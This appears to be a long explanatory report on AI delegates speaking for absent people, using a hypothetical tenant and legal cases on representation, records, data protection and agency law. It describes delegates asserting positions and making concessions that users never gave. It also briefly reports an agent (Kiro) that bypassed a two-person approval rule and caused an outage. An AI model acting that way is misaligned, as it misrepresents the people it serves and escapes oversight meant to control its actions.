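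On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. Because Horcasitas's lawyer had not objected to the video at the time, the judges could intervene only for a fundamental error, and they found one. Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair* that the court accepted the genuine footage of Pelkey but objected to the synthetic parts, which presented his sister's imagined statements as coming directly from him and so weren't reliable enough. According to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026), the state and the family had argued on appeal that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work. Horcasitas's lawyer answered that the video itself never disclosed who wrote the words, CBS News reports.

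The judges held that the likeness's opening disclosure didn't cure the problem. The likeness had also called itself a true representation of who Pelkey was. Dewald got into trouble for not disclosing his avatar, but Wales had disclosed hers. A label on Nadia's delegate would therefore be of limited help, because neighbours who know that an AI is speaking can still believe that Nadia wants a ban if they hear it say "I want a ban".

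Wales told Gault (2026), in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, that she is ready to read the same script aloud herself at the new hearing if the ruling survives the prosecutors' appeal, and that she believes this would be lawful. Her listeners could then weigh the script as a sister's belief about her brother, which she has every right to offer.

The ruling protects Horcasitas. According to ABC15's *Arizona appeals court throws out sentence*, the court held that a family's right to speak does not override a defendant's right to due process. The appeal didn't depend on whether Pelkey himself had any right over what his likeness was made to say to his killer. Similarly, if Nadia's neighbours rejected her delegate's speech as unreliable, they would be protecting their own decision, and that may or may not help her.

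### Refusing a representative

American courts have a fuller set of rules for people who are alive, present and unhappy with whoever speaks for them. These rules concern criminal trials and come from the Sixth Amendment, which guarantees defendants the assistance of a lawyer.

In *Faretta v. California* (1975), Anthony Faretta faced a charge of grand theft and asked to defend himself because he thought the public defender's office had too many cases. The trial judge agreed at first, but later questioned Faretta on hearsay and jury selection, was dissatisfied with his answers and appointed a public defender. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a defendant may refuse a lawyer if he does so voluntarily and understands what he is giving up. The majority accepted that most defendants would do better with a lawyer, but reasoned that "personal liberties are not rooted in the law of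 averages" and that the defendant is the one who bears the consequences of a conviction.

This reasoning also applies well to someone who objects to an AI delegate. If Nadia wants to speak for herself, her objection still holds even if delegates usually argue better than tenants do or guess most people's views correctly. A later case, *McKaskle v. Wiggins* (1984), allows a standby lawyer to help a defendant who doesn't want one, as long as the defendant keeps control of his case and the jury can still see that he is representing himself. Similarly, a delegate could stay in the meeting after Nadia arrives to look up the building's rules, if the neighbours can tell that she is in charge.

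The analogy is limited because *Faretta* restrains a state that is trying to convict someone, and a tenants' committee has no comparable power over Nadia. Even in criminal cases, the right has limits. The Supreme Court declined to extend it to appeals in 2000, and in 2008 it let states require lawyers for some defendants whose mental illness leaves them unable to conduct their own defence. A supporter of automatic delegates could also argue that Faretta had a lawyer by default and had to ask to represent himself, much as a tenant would have to opt out of having a delegate. But Faretta knew he had a lawyer and was in the room to object. An opt-out is of little use to Nadia if she first learns about her delegate from the minutes, after it has already spoken for her.

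*McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) concerns a client who lost control of what his lawyer said for him. Robert McCoy was charged with killing three members of his estranged wife's family. He insisted that he was innocent and had been out of the state. His lawyer, whom McCoy's parents had hired, thought the evidence was overwhelming. Hoping to spare McCoy a death sentence, he told the jury that McCoy had committed the killings, although McCoy objected before and during the trial. The jury sentenced McCoy to death anyway. The Supreme Court, again by six to three, ordered a new trial and didn't require McCoy to show that the admission had changed the result.

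The majority held that the lawyer manages the trial, which includes choosing arguments and deciding when to object to evidence, while the client sets the aim of the defence, including whether to maintain his innocence. By analogy, a delegate could choose the order of Nadia's arguments but could not decide that she would be better off without a music room. The trustee that argues for a ban because a woman of 67 needs her sleep makes much the same mistake as McCoy's lawyer, with equally good intentions. The ruling also conflicts with judging a representative purely by results, since McCoy would have had the same complaint if the strategy had worked.

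One part of this division works badly for an AI stand-in that speaks in the first person. Jurors know that a lawyer's arguments are the lawyer's work, so a client loses little if he would have argued differently. But when a delegate says "I need quiet for my prayers", the neighbours take this as Nadia's own reason. The represented person should therefore probably decide the reasons as well as the aims.

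McCoy also objected loudly, but most people whose delegates misrepresent them will be silent. In the earlier *Florida v. Nixon* (2004), a lawyer explained several times that he planned to concede guilt, and his client neither agreed nor refused. The Supreme Court held that the lawyer didn't need the client's express consent to go ahead. Silence can therefore sometimes be enough, but only after someone has asked the client. Nobody asked Nadia anything, so even *Nixon* doesn't support her delegate.

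Ordinary agency law, rather than any of these cases, would govern a quarrel over a music room. It includes rules on ratification and on apparent authority, which can bind a person who led others to think that someone spoke for her. The constitutional cases still offer a sensible minimum: a person can dismiss her stand-in, and it can't give up her aims while she objects.

### Approval or a twin agent

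One way to build this in is to require Nadia to read and approve each statement the delegate drafts before it goes to the committee. This covers statements and concessions directly, and she would have stopped the speech about prayer at the first line.

The main drawback of approval is the time it takes, and the delegate exists because Nadia has little to spare. If every offer in Project Deal had needed approval, the employees would have done much of the haggling themselves. People also tire of approving things, and Pan and colleagues found that consultation doesn't help users who leave everything to the agent. If Nadia approves a statement without reading it, that is arguably worse for her than not approving it at all, because she will find it harder to disown afterwards. An operator who wants things to move faster might also count an hour without a reply as a yes, which would bring back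 the problem that approval was supposed to solve.

In 2026, Andersson and Elmqvist proposed a different design, the "twin agent", which draws on how a particular person thinks and communicates to answer colleagues when that person is unavailable. It must never impersonate the person or take actions on their behalf, whereas engineers usually want a digital twin to be as exact a copy as possible. The agent should trace its claims to something the person produced, such as a project brief, and make clear when it has gone beyond its documents. Colleagues should also have an easy way to take their doubts to the real person. A twin agent for Nadia might tell the committee, "She wrote to the manager in March that she misses her piano. She hasn't mentioned closing times." It would have no vote, and if its file held only her age and religion, it would have no source for claims like these.

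This design spares Nadia the constant requests, but nothing she has a say in can be settled until she turns up or replies. If the vote is tonight, the committee learns something about her and then decides without her. The neighbours also learn about her position without promising anything in return, which matters if they are bargaining with her.

The rule against committing her restrains only the agent, so listeners can still act on what it says. Andersson and Elmqvist suggest that people could use a twin agent to test how a colleague might react to a proposal before presenting it. If the neighbours try out a midnight closing time on Nadia's twin, get a discouraging answer and drop the idea, they have in effect let the twin refuse for her. Pelkey's likeness also had no power to decide anything, and it said what it was, yet the judge took its words as Pelkey's own forgiveness of his killer.

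Andersson and Elmqvist add that colleagues can't check a twin's answers from the outside, so they may never learn when it tends to fail, unlike with most software. Doubting a twin can also feel like doubting a friend, so people may not voice their doubts. Nobody has yet tested whether the proposed safeguards change what listeners believe.

The two designs can be combined. A delegate could relay what Nadia has already put on record, with its source, without asking her each time. It would need her approval for anything it inferred and her explicit agreement to any concession. With an almost empty file on the night of the music-room debate, it would have sent her one question and otherwise stayed silent. Even one question may be too many for a busy tenant, and if she doesn't answer before the vote, the committee must either wait for her or decide without her.

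## How a stand-in's statements become the person's official record

Suppose the committee decides without waiting for Nadia. Her delegate has argued for a ban, and the secretary has written in the minutes that she opposes the music room. She can dismiss the delegate the next morning, but anyone who missed the meeting will take her position from the minutes, and the landlord may copy it into his files.

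### How a guess hardens

Each time someone copies the guess, it can lose some of the detail that showed it was one.

| Stage | What a reader would find about Nadia | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Probably 3 out of 10, judging by age and religion | Nothing |
| Speech | "I oppose the music room" | The uncertainty and the basis for the guess |
| Minutes | Nadia opposes the music room | The fact that a delegate said it |
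| Summary for the landlord | An older tenant objects to noise | The room, and how mild the opposition was |
| Tenant profile | Sensitive to noise | The date and the source |

A stand-in's statements can become the person's official record without anyone in the chain being careless. Secretaries try to keep minutes short, and a landlord with 200 tenants doesn't need a paragraph on each of them.

A year later, the tenants argue about piano practice, and a new delegate finds "sensitive to noise" in Nadia's file. It can't tell that the phrase came from an earlier delegate's guess, so it treats it as something she said. In the weighted average, the guess now counts as information about Nadia herself rather than about her group.

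This makes the guess harder to correct. In the earlier example, the group figure was 3, and three remarks from Nadia at 8 moved the estimate past the midpoint. Suppose her file also contains five entries that all derive from the first delegate's 3, and the system counts each one as a separate statement by her. Her first real remark then moves the estimate only to 3.5 instead of 4.0, and she needs seven remarks to pass the midpoint. After that first remark, w is already 0.6, so the system appears to rely mostly on her own words, although five of the six statements aren't hers.

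People can make the same mistake. If Nadia tells her neighbours that she wants to practise the piano, they may check the minutes, the summary and the profile, and find that all three contradict her. The documents seem to confirm one another because they have the same source. Someone may also have relied on them by then. If the landlord assured a nurse who works nights that Nadia can't stand noise, and the nurse then rented the flat next door, the nurse has a good reason to hold Nadia to the record.

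### Habermolt

Several of these steps already happen automatically on Habermolt, the platform where AI agents discuss public questions for their users. By May 2026, Low and colleagues had counted 159 agents, 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions.

An agent learns about its user through a casual chat. It chooses what to save in its memory, a text document that it uses in every later discussion. At intervals the user chooses, it looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it has enough information about the user. It then writes an opinion of two to four sentences on behalf of the user, who is usually absent. It can also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks everyone's proposals. The platform applies the Schulze method to the rankings, and the winner becomes the consensus statement.

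An agent must write that it has no clear position if its memory gives no clear signal on a topic, an instruction that would have helped Nadia. Otherwise, it must open with a definite claim and avoid "however" and other hedges, so a weak inference can sound as firm as a strong conviction. When the agent later ranks the proposals, its instructions label the text it wrote "Your Human's Opinion on This Topic", even though the user hasn't seen it yet.

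The platform can even assign a user preferences that nobody formed. When someone adds a proposal later, it goes in the middle of every existing ranking until each agent updates its own.

The agents tended to produce similar opinions, which suggests that they don't always convey individual views. Low and colleagues compared the opinions within each discussion using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning. The 766 opinions that agents wrote on their own averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the 33 that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747, so the similarity probably doesn't come from one model's habits.

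This is only indirect evidence of misrepresentation. Users who agree with one another should have similar opinions, and those who completed an interview may have had more unusual ones. A varied set of opinions could also be wrong about everyone. Asking users whether they recognised the opinions as their own would be more informative.

In another test, two language models judged whether Habermolt's consensus statements represented the participants better than a statement that a model had written in one go. Habermolt's statements did well, but the judges relied on each agent's memory and the opinion the agent had written. If both were wrong about a user, a statement could score well by matching the error.

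Users can edit anything their agent has written, but of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on Habermolt, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check their agents when nothing depends on the result, so tenants might be more careful about a room in their own building. Still, the only check on most of the opinions on the platform was the agent's own judgement that it knew enough.

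The platform tries to bring users back with a weekly email about one thing their agent has done. A language model checks the agent's actions against the agent's memory and picks the one that seems most likely to misrepresent the user. This could catch an agent that ignored Nadia's 8. But if the memory already contained "opposes late music", a speech for a ban would appear to represent her accurately.

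When users did make corrections, these mostly went into the agent's memory and affected its future opinions. Similar opinions it had already submitted elsewhere stayed the same unless the user found and changed each one. Low and colleagues point out that this problem gets worse the more active an agent has been.

They also can't tell from a revision whether the agent made a mistake or the user changed their mind, so they suggest asking the user. The answer should determine what happens to the old entries. The minutes were right when the secretary wrote them if a neighbour has since persuaded Nadia to support the music room, but wrong if she wanted it all along.

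Users' few written complaints suggest that agents often overstate things. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure, and another wanted "always" softened to "generally". The ban on hedging may have contributed. Correcting an agent didn't always work. One user objected to an opinion in favour of world government, pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent accepted the point but kept its conclusion, and the user gave up.

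### AI-written case files

A mistake in an official file can matter more, because strangers use the file to make decisions about someone who may never read it. Many British social workers now use AI tools that record conversations and draft case notes. CARE (2026), a Christian charity, reports that 85 local authorities use them in social care. These tools come close to being stand-ins when later readers take the notes as the person's own account, although nobody uses them to speak for anyone.

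The figure comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI. It interviewed 39 people, mostly social workers, for its 2026 report on these tools. CASCAIDr (2026), an advice service for social care, adds that the study covered 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a CELCIS webinar for people who work with children, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described some of the errors. One tool had recorded signs of suicidal thoughts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation. Other notes gave the wrong names, or covered the weather or a family's pets when the important point was that the parents' arguments were distressing a child.

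The social worker deleted the reference to suicidal thoughts before the note reached the authority's system. According to CARE's summary, such warnings appeared in official records, which goes further than the case Bruff described. Other errors may get through because social workers vary widely in how carefully they check the drafts. Some read them line by line and save no time, while others spend two minutes looking for obvious mistakes. None of those interviewed thought they had filed an error, but some believed they had seen errors in colleagues' notes. Nobody knows how common such errors are, since local authorities mostly measure how much time the tools save. The institute concludes in *Scribe and Prejudice*, in a passage Rowley quotes, that the tools create "new mechanisms for people's experiences to be misrepresented in official records".

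Handwritten notes can also be wrong. Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, said at the same webinar that the tools had made records more detailed and accurate. He thinks adults who ask to read their childhood files will now find a fuller account. His staff must edit every note before they file it. Social workers also told the researchers that they listened better when they didn't have to write.

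The errors Bruff described weren't clearly stereotypes, but another study found gender bias in AI summaries. According to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care*, words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men. Similar needs in women were more likely to be omitted or described in milder terms. Even if a woman explained her needs clearly and her social worker recorded them correctly, the next reader could still get a weaker version, and would have no reason to suspect bias without seeing the summary of a man with the same needs.

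A human check makes people more willing to trust these notes. Jed Meers, whose research with colleagues appears in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026), described to the webinar an experiment in which English carers read about a social care assessment. The social worker either took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply when no check was mentioned. When the social worker checked the summary, carers rated the AI notes above handwritten ones for transparency but below them for privacy. The carers were told only that a check had taken place, not how long it took.

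### Godwin v Godwin

A court may distrust a statement because an AI system helped write it, even if nobody can point to an error. In *William Quentin Godwin v Jason Peter Godwin* (Klein, 2026), the court had to decide whether a man's body should be cremated in England, as his son William wanted, or buried in France, as his son Jason wanted. Jason and his former wife had both used ChatGPT on their witness statements. They said that it had helped only with spelling, grammar and presentation, and had not added, removed or moved any words.

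Klein saw no good reason for the witnesses to have used ChatGPT, and he had not received their first drafts. Both statements called it a "digital assistant", a phrase he thought ChatGPT might have supplied. He couldn't be sure the statements were in the witnesses' own words, so he treated their evidence cautiously. The law-firm article on Mondaq reports that he gave the statements reduced weight, but Klein used that phrase only when he repeated an earlier judge's warning about statements that broke the rules. He also had other reasons to be cautious about Jason, and he rejected the pair's claim that the father had often asked for burial in France because nothing else supported it. It's therefore unclear from the judgment how much using ChatGPT hurt their case. Klein ordered a burial in England.

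A court might be just as wary of a speech by Nadia's delegate. But if she used ChatGPT to write a letter correcting the minutes, the court might doubt the letter too.

The Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure in England and Wales, has proposed a stricter approach in which trial witness statements would carry a declaration that AI had not generated, strengthened, diluted or rephrased the evidence. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* expresses doubt that courts could reliably detect a breach, and notes that AI could help people with learning difficulties to explain themselves. The proposal covers only statements prepared with a lawyer, so it would not have applied to the Godwins, who represented themselves.

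The same judgment describes several records of what the father wanted that caused trouble without any AI. One was a letter to a French court, bearing his signature, which gave England as his permanent home. Klein was sure that William had written it alone and gave it no weight. Social workers had separately recorded the father as saying that William was acting out of greed. When William confronted him in hospital and secretly recorded the conversation, the father said he hadn't done anything. Klein thought the recording would not have led the social workers to change their notes, because they couldn't know how William had obtained it. He didn't find that the notes were wrong, and the father was by then frail and confused. But the case shows how hard it can be for a person's later words to change an official record of their earlier ones.

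Even an authentic record can mislead people if they forget the reason for it. In his 2003 will, the father asked to be buried in a particular French village. Klein concluded that he had chosen it because his partner expected to be buried there, but that relationship had ended about 15 years before he died. Klein could work this out because the will mentioned her. A landlord who reads "sensitive to noise" has no similar information to help him judge whether the entry still applies.

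### Coming to believe the record

Nadia herself might start to believe the minutes' account of her. In 2005, the psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the psychologists used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they had chosen that face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

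Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested whether such a switch could change political opinions, in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their views on current political issues. The researchers secretly altered some of the answers to indicate the opposite position, then showed them to the participants. One group only had to confirm the answers, while the other also had to give reasons for them. Participants corrected only about half of the altered answers.

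The researchers asked about the same issues again later in the session and a week afterwards. Opinions in both groups had shifted towards the false answers, and the shift was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. Participants who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the answers, but those who were more involved in politics did not.

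Nadia's situation differs from the experiments because she never gave an answer that someone could alter. If she reads the minutes the next day, she'll probably remember that she wasn't there. She also cares more about a piano than many people care about a tax policy. The experiments apply better to a tenant with no firm views who let a delegate handle dozens of small questions. Six months later, a neighbour asks the tenant why she opposed the bicycle shed. She assumes she had a reason, comes up with one, perhaps that the shed would have blocked the light, and may then really oppose it.

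A delegate also supplies its own reasons, and the experiments don't show whether reading these would have the same effect as inventing them. Judges worry about a similar problem with witnesses. Mondaq describes a rape trial, *R v FGD*, in which the main prosecution witness had a chatbot summarise her account and suggest answers for cross-examination. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was improper coaching but ordered a retrial rather than ending the case. After a witness rehearses a chatbot's version of her evidence, neither she nor the jury can easily tell which parts she remembered.

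### Believing the first statement

If Nadia does object, people may still believe the record over her. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey studies an extreme version of this problem in *False Confessions and Testimonial Injustice* (2020). Police can obtain a confession by isolating, deceiving or exhausting a suspect. Lackey argues that courts then give the confession too much credibility and the suspect's later retraction too little. They treat him as a reliable source about himself only when he speaks under pressure. She calls this excess credibility agential testimonial injustice, because the police obtained the confession by bypassing his ability to decide what to say.

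A confession can outweigh even physical evidence. In 2009, an Illinois jury convicted Juan Rivera of murder based on a confession he had withdrawn long before, even though DNA from the crime scene belonged to another man. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2011.

Nadia's neighbours would make a similar error if they trusted the minutes over what she tells them in person. The delegate also bypassed her ability to decide what to say, more completely than any interrogator could, because she had no part in the speech. In both cases, changing the story can look suspicious.

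But people believe confessions partly because they assume that nobody would admit to a crime he hadn't committed. Nadia would lose nothing by opposing a music room, so her neighbours have no such reason to believe the delegate. She also only has to explain that she didn't make the statement, whereas Rivera had to explain why he had said something false, which is hard to do convincingly. Her explanation should be enough for most of her neighbours, as long as they remember that a delegate spoke for her.

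The comparison becomes stronger as that memory fades. Once the minutes attribute the statement directly to Nadia, "I never said that" sounds like a denial of something she did say. The comparison is stronger still if she approved the draft without reading it. She then has to explain a false statement of her own, as Rivera did, but she has no interrogator to blame. A note in the minutes that a delegate spoke without consulting her would prevent most of this.

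### The record in an American court

Suppose Nadia claims compensation in a US federal court because the landlord promised a music room and the committee rejected it. The landlord produces the minutes to show that she never wanted the room. Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the hearing and offered as proof that it is true. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence exempts statements offered against the party who made them. It also exempts statements the party adopted, statements by a person the party authorised to speak on the subject, and statements by the party's agent or employee on a matter within the scope of that relationship.

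The rule gives Nadia some protection, because the landlord can't prove that the delegate had authority just by showing that it claimed to speak for her. He needs other evidence, such as settings she chose or instructions she gave, and if he set up the delegate himself, he may have none. He could argue instead that she adopted its statements by staying silent after he sent her the minutes, but that works only if a reasonable person in her position would have objected. Over 90% of Habermolt's users never revised an opinion, so silence about an agent's statement is poor evidence of agreement.

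It is unclear whether the rule applies to an AI delegate, because the drafters wrote it for statements by people. If it doesn't apply, that could hurt Nadia, because the ban on hearsay also covers only statements by people. In 2015, a federal appeals court held that a marker Google Earth had placed on a map automatically was not hearsay, since no person had asserted anything. If a court treated the delegate's speech the same way, the landlord would no longer need the exception, and Nadia would have to argue that the speech was unreliable or irrelevant. The comparison may not hold, though, because a map marker is very different from a sentence beginning "I oppose".

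Even if the court admits the minutes, Nadia can testify that they are wrong, and the jury can believe her. If the court excludes them, the ruling would apply only to that trial. It would not correct the minutes, and the landlord could go on using his tenant profile.

### Correcting a file in Europe

European law comes closer to giving Nadia what she needs. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which applies in the European Union and in a similar form in the UK, organisations must keep personal data accurate and take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data. A person can require an organisation to correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement of her own. She can also have it restrict how it uses disputed data while it checks them. The organisation must pass any correction on to everyone who received the data, unless this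 is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Habermolt has no similar step for passing on corrections to earlier opinions.

It is hard to decide when an inferred opinion counts as inaccurate. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that personal data include opinions and assessments about someone, and that the accuracy of data depends on their purpose. A candidate can't demand that an examination board correct his wrong answers, because the board keeps them to show what he knew at the time.

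European regulators discuss a closer case in their guidelines on profiling, in which a surgery's computer places a patient in a group with a high risk of heart disease. The profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never develops the disease, because it means only that he is more likely to. He can still add a statement, for example that a better test has found no sign of risk. The UK regulator similarly advises that an opinion is hard to call inaccurate if the file clearly shows that it is an opinion and whose it is.

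Whether Nadia can get an entry corrected or removed therefore depends on its wording. "Nadia opposes the music room" is a factual claim about what she thinks, and it is false, so she should be able to have it corrected. "Nadia's delegate said that she opposes the music room" accurately describes what happened at the meeting. She could ask the secretary to add that the delegate had never consulted her, but probably not to delete the sentence. The hardest entry to remove would be "tenants of her age and religion are likely to oppose it", which might be correct as a statistic. She could argue that the landlord keeps it to predict what she herself will accept, and that it is inaccurate for that purpose now that she has told him what she thinks. That argument seems right, but the landlord could reply with the heart-disease example.

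If the landlord honestly labels the guess as a guess, Nadia may find it harder to have it removed. This matters less when readers see the label, because they are less likely to rely on the guess, so the label has to stay attached when someone copies the entry. The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that data protection law gives people too little control over what others infer about them, and proposed a "right to reasonable inferences". It would require organisations that draw high-risk inferences to justify in advance why their data are relevant and their method is reliable. A landlord would struggle to justify inferring an opinion about a music room from someone's religion.

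Nadia can't use any of these rights until she finds out the entry exists. She can ask the landlord for a copy of her data, but she would first need a reason to suspect him. If she succeeds, he must correct the profile and tell the people he sent it to. But the committee won't have to vote again, and the nurse next door will still remember hearing that Nadia can't stand noise.

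## Who answers for what a stand-in says

Correcting the landlord's profile won't undo an agreement that a delegate made in Nadia's name. Suppose the delegate settled her claim over the kitchen without asking her, accepting $500 and a promise of quiet after nine when she would have held out for $700. Does the agreement bind her, and who should make up the $200? At least five parties might be responsible.

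| Party | Reason to hold them responsible | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, the represented person | If she chose to bargain through software, the other side shouldn't pay for its mistakes | She may not have chosen it, and she is the person it got wrong |
| Whoever deployed the delegate | They decided what it could do without asking her | They can't see why the model guessed as it did |
| The developer of the model | Nobody else can reduce stereotyping in every delegate that uses the model | It made a general tool and has never heard of Nadia |
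| The host of the proceeding | It could have asked for proof that she approved | Volunteers who run a meeting can't test software |
| The party who relied on the statement | One message to Nadia would have revealed the mistake | A representative is of little use if the other side must check everything with the person anyway |

If Nadia set up the delegate herself, the first two rows describe the same person. If her landlord or her niece did, that person is usually the best place to start when working out who is responsible. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure between AI agents and the people who used or encountered them. Every kind occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent worked largely alone. What people could notice, stop or undo depended heavily on how much the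 agent did between human checks, which is a choice made at deployment. The model that settled Nadia's claim could just as easily have been set up to draft a reply and wait for her approval.

Some of the incidents harmed people who had never used the agent. Amazon's Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve such changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service couldn't have prevented this, just as a tenant who doesn't know she has a delegate can't prevent the harm it does her. Wang and colleagues worked from two public databases, so they can't say how often such failures happen. A delegate that quietly gives away $200 would probably never appear in either database.

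The developer of the underlying model is further from the harm. In England, the main guidance is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a July 2026 legal statement on unintended harm. *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, explains that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for uses it couldn't foresee. A company that builds a narrow application may owe one if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, harmful and hard for users to detect. A company that sells delegates for tenants' disputes fits that description fairly well. The model's developer could say it didn't foresee a quarrel over Nadia's kitchen, but would find it harder to call stereotyping unforeseeable, since researchers have documented it for years.

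### How an agent can bind someone

Whether the settlement binds Nadia depends mainly on agency law, which governs people (agents) who act for others (principals). The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, describes several ways an agent can bind a principal, three of which matter here.

An agent has actual authority to take an action if they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants them to take it. If Nadia tells her niece to get whatever she can for the kitchen, the niece has actual authority to settle for $500, but she wouldn't if Nadia had told her not to go below $700.

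Apparent authority depends on what the other side reasonably believes, and that belief must come from something the principal said or did. Suppose Nadia tells the landlord that her niece is handling the claim, but tells only her niece not to settle for less than $700. A settlement for $500 would bind Nadia, although she could claim the difference from her niece. The niece could not create apparent authority just by telling the landlord that she had authority.

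Ratification, or later approval, makes an agreement as binding as if the principal had authorised it from the start. Nadia could ratify the settlement by cashing a cheque that the landlord had marked as full payment. But ratification generally requires her to know the important facts, so cashing the cheque wouldn't count if she thought it was a refund of rent. She also can't ratify only part of the deal by keeping the $500 and pursuing the rest of her claim.

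An AI delegate cannot be an agent in this legal sense, because agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. An agent acts for the principal under her control, owes her loyalty, and can be sued for disloyalty. Software can't consent or pay damages. The Restatement's commentary therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions unexpectedly. English law doesn't recognise AI systems as legal persons either. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) raises the question of whether that should change, but legal personality would help Nadia only if the delegate also had money or insurance.

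Treating the delegate as a tool can be worse for Nadia than treating it as an agent. If a human agent exceeds their instructions, the landlord can hold Nadia to what they said only if he shows that she gave him some reason to trust the agent. If a tool produces the wrong figure, he can argue that the figure is hers, as it would be if she had mistyped it in a letter.

### Who set up Nadia's delegate

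If Nadia set up the delegate, told it to negotiate and gave the landlord its address, the settlement probably binds her whichever approach a court takes. She took the risk of letting it bargain without a minimum figure.

If the landlord set up the delegate instead, he couldn't claim apparent authority, because Nadia did nothing to make him think it spoke for her. He would have to rely on the clause in her lease about tenants who don't answer his letters. A court might read this clause as allowing the delegate to take part in a discussion but not to give up a claim against him. Agency law generally forbids an agent to act for the other side without the principal's informed consent, and the same concern applies to a tool that the other side controls.

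If the niece set up the stand-in without telling Nadia, the settlement doesn't bind Nadia unless she ratifies it. The niece might be liable to the landlord, because a person who makes a contract for someone else usually implicitly promises that they have authority to do so. Courts would have to decide whether this also applies when they make the contract through software.

### Rules for contracts made by software

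The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 is law in every American state except New York. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, but its official commentary treats the program as a tool. Two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. Nadia therefore can't escape the settlement merely because she never read it.

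The Act also lets an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent avoid the result if the program gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must report the error promptly, return anything they received and not have benefited from it. This protects a shopper who orders 100 lamps instead of 10, but it doesn't help Nadia, because she typed nothing and the error came from the software on her own side. She would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. The Act covers only people who have agreed to deal with each other electronically.

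The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the United Nations body for international trade law, addresses errors by a party's own software. If the parties haven't agreed on a procedure, it attributes an automated action to the person who used the system for that purpose. The accompanying guide lists circumstances that help to identify this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled it and who benefited from the action. If the landlord set up Nadia's delegate, all three point to him, so he would in effect be both parties to the deal.

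If Nadia deployed the stand-in, she couldn't avoid responsibility just because the result surprised her. An optional article would make an exception if she could not reasonably have expected the concession and the landlord knew, or had reason to know, that she didn't expect it.

A stereotype makes the second condition hard to meet. If the delegate had accepted $5, the landlord would have known that something was wrong. But if he shares the delegate's assumption that a devout retired woman would rather have quiet than a fight over money, the settlement would not surprise him. The law protects Nadia less well against stereotyped errors than against absurd ones, because stereotyped errors tend to look reasonable to people who share the stereotype.

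The UN General Assembly recommended the model law to all states in December 2024, but it has legal force only where a state enacts it. The Commonwealth's 2025 *Model Law on Digital Trade* also covers automated contracting, according to the Cambridge International Law Journal.

In April 2025, members of the European Law Institute, an independent organisation that drafts proposals for legal reform, adopted proposed rules that favour consumers more. The rules apply when a consumer uses a digital assistant to deal with a business, so they might cover Nadia if her landlord is a company. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) describes them as limiting the attribution of an assistant's actions to the consumer when those actions depart from reasonable expectations. Suppliers must also keep the consumer in control by having her confirm actions, giving her a chance to object, or letting her opt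 out entirely. Confirmation would have saved Nadia's claim, but a chance to object would have helped only if she had noticed it in time.

At the same event, the law professor Sophia Tang questioned whether this was fair to businesses, which can't predict when a customer's assistant will misbehave. She also thought some of the liability rules might be too heavy for suppliers. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that overly rigid duties could discourage innovation. Tang's concern about fairness is reasonable for a small shop that relied on a normal-looking order, but weaker for a landlord who knew that the delegate had never spoken to his tenant. These rules are still proposals.

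### Blaming the AI

A company can't escape responsibility by claiming that its chatbot acted independently, at least according to the best-known case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot wrongly answered that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation. The decision doesn't bind other courts, though lawyers in many countries cite it.

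Moffatt relied on what Air Canada's chatbot said, and in Nadia's dispute the landlord is the one relying on what the delegate said. The reasoning that held Air Canada to its chatbot's promise could therefore hold Nadia to her delegate's concession if she deployed it. That reasoning protects her only if someone else deployed the delegate, and even then she would need a different legal claim, because she wasn't misled by what it said.

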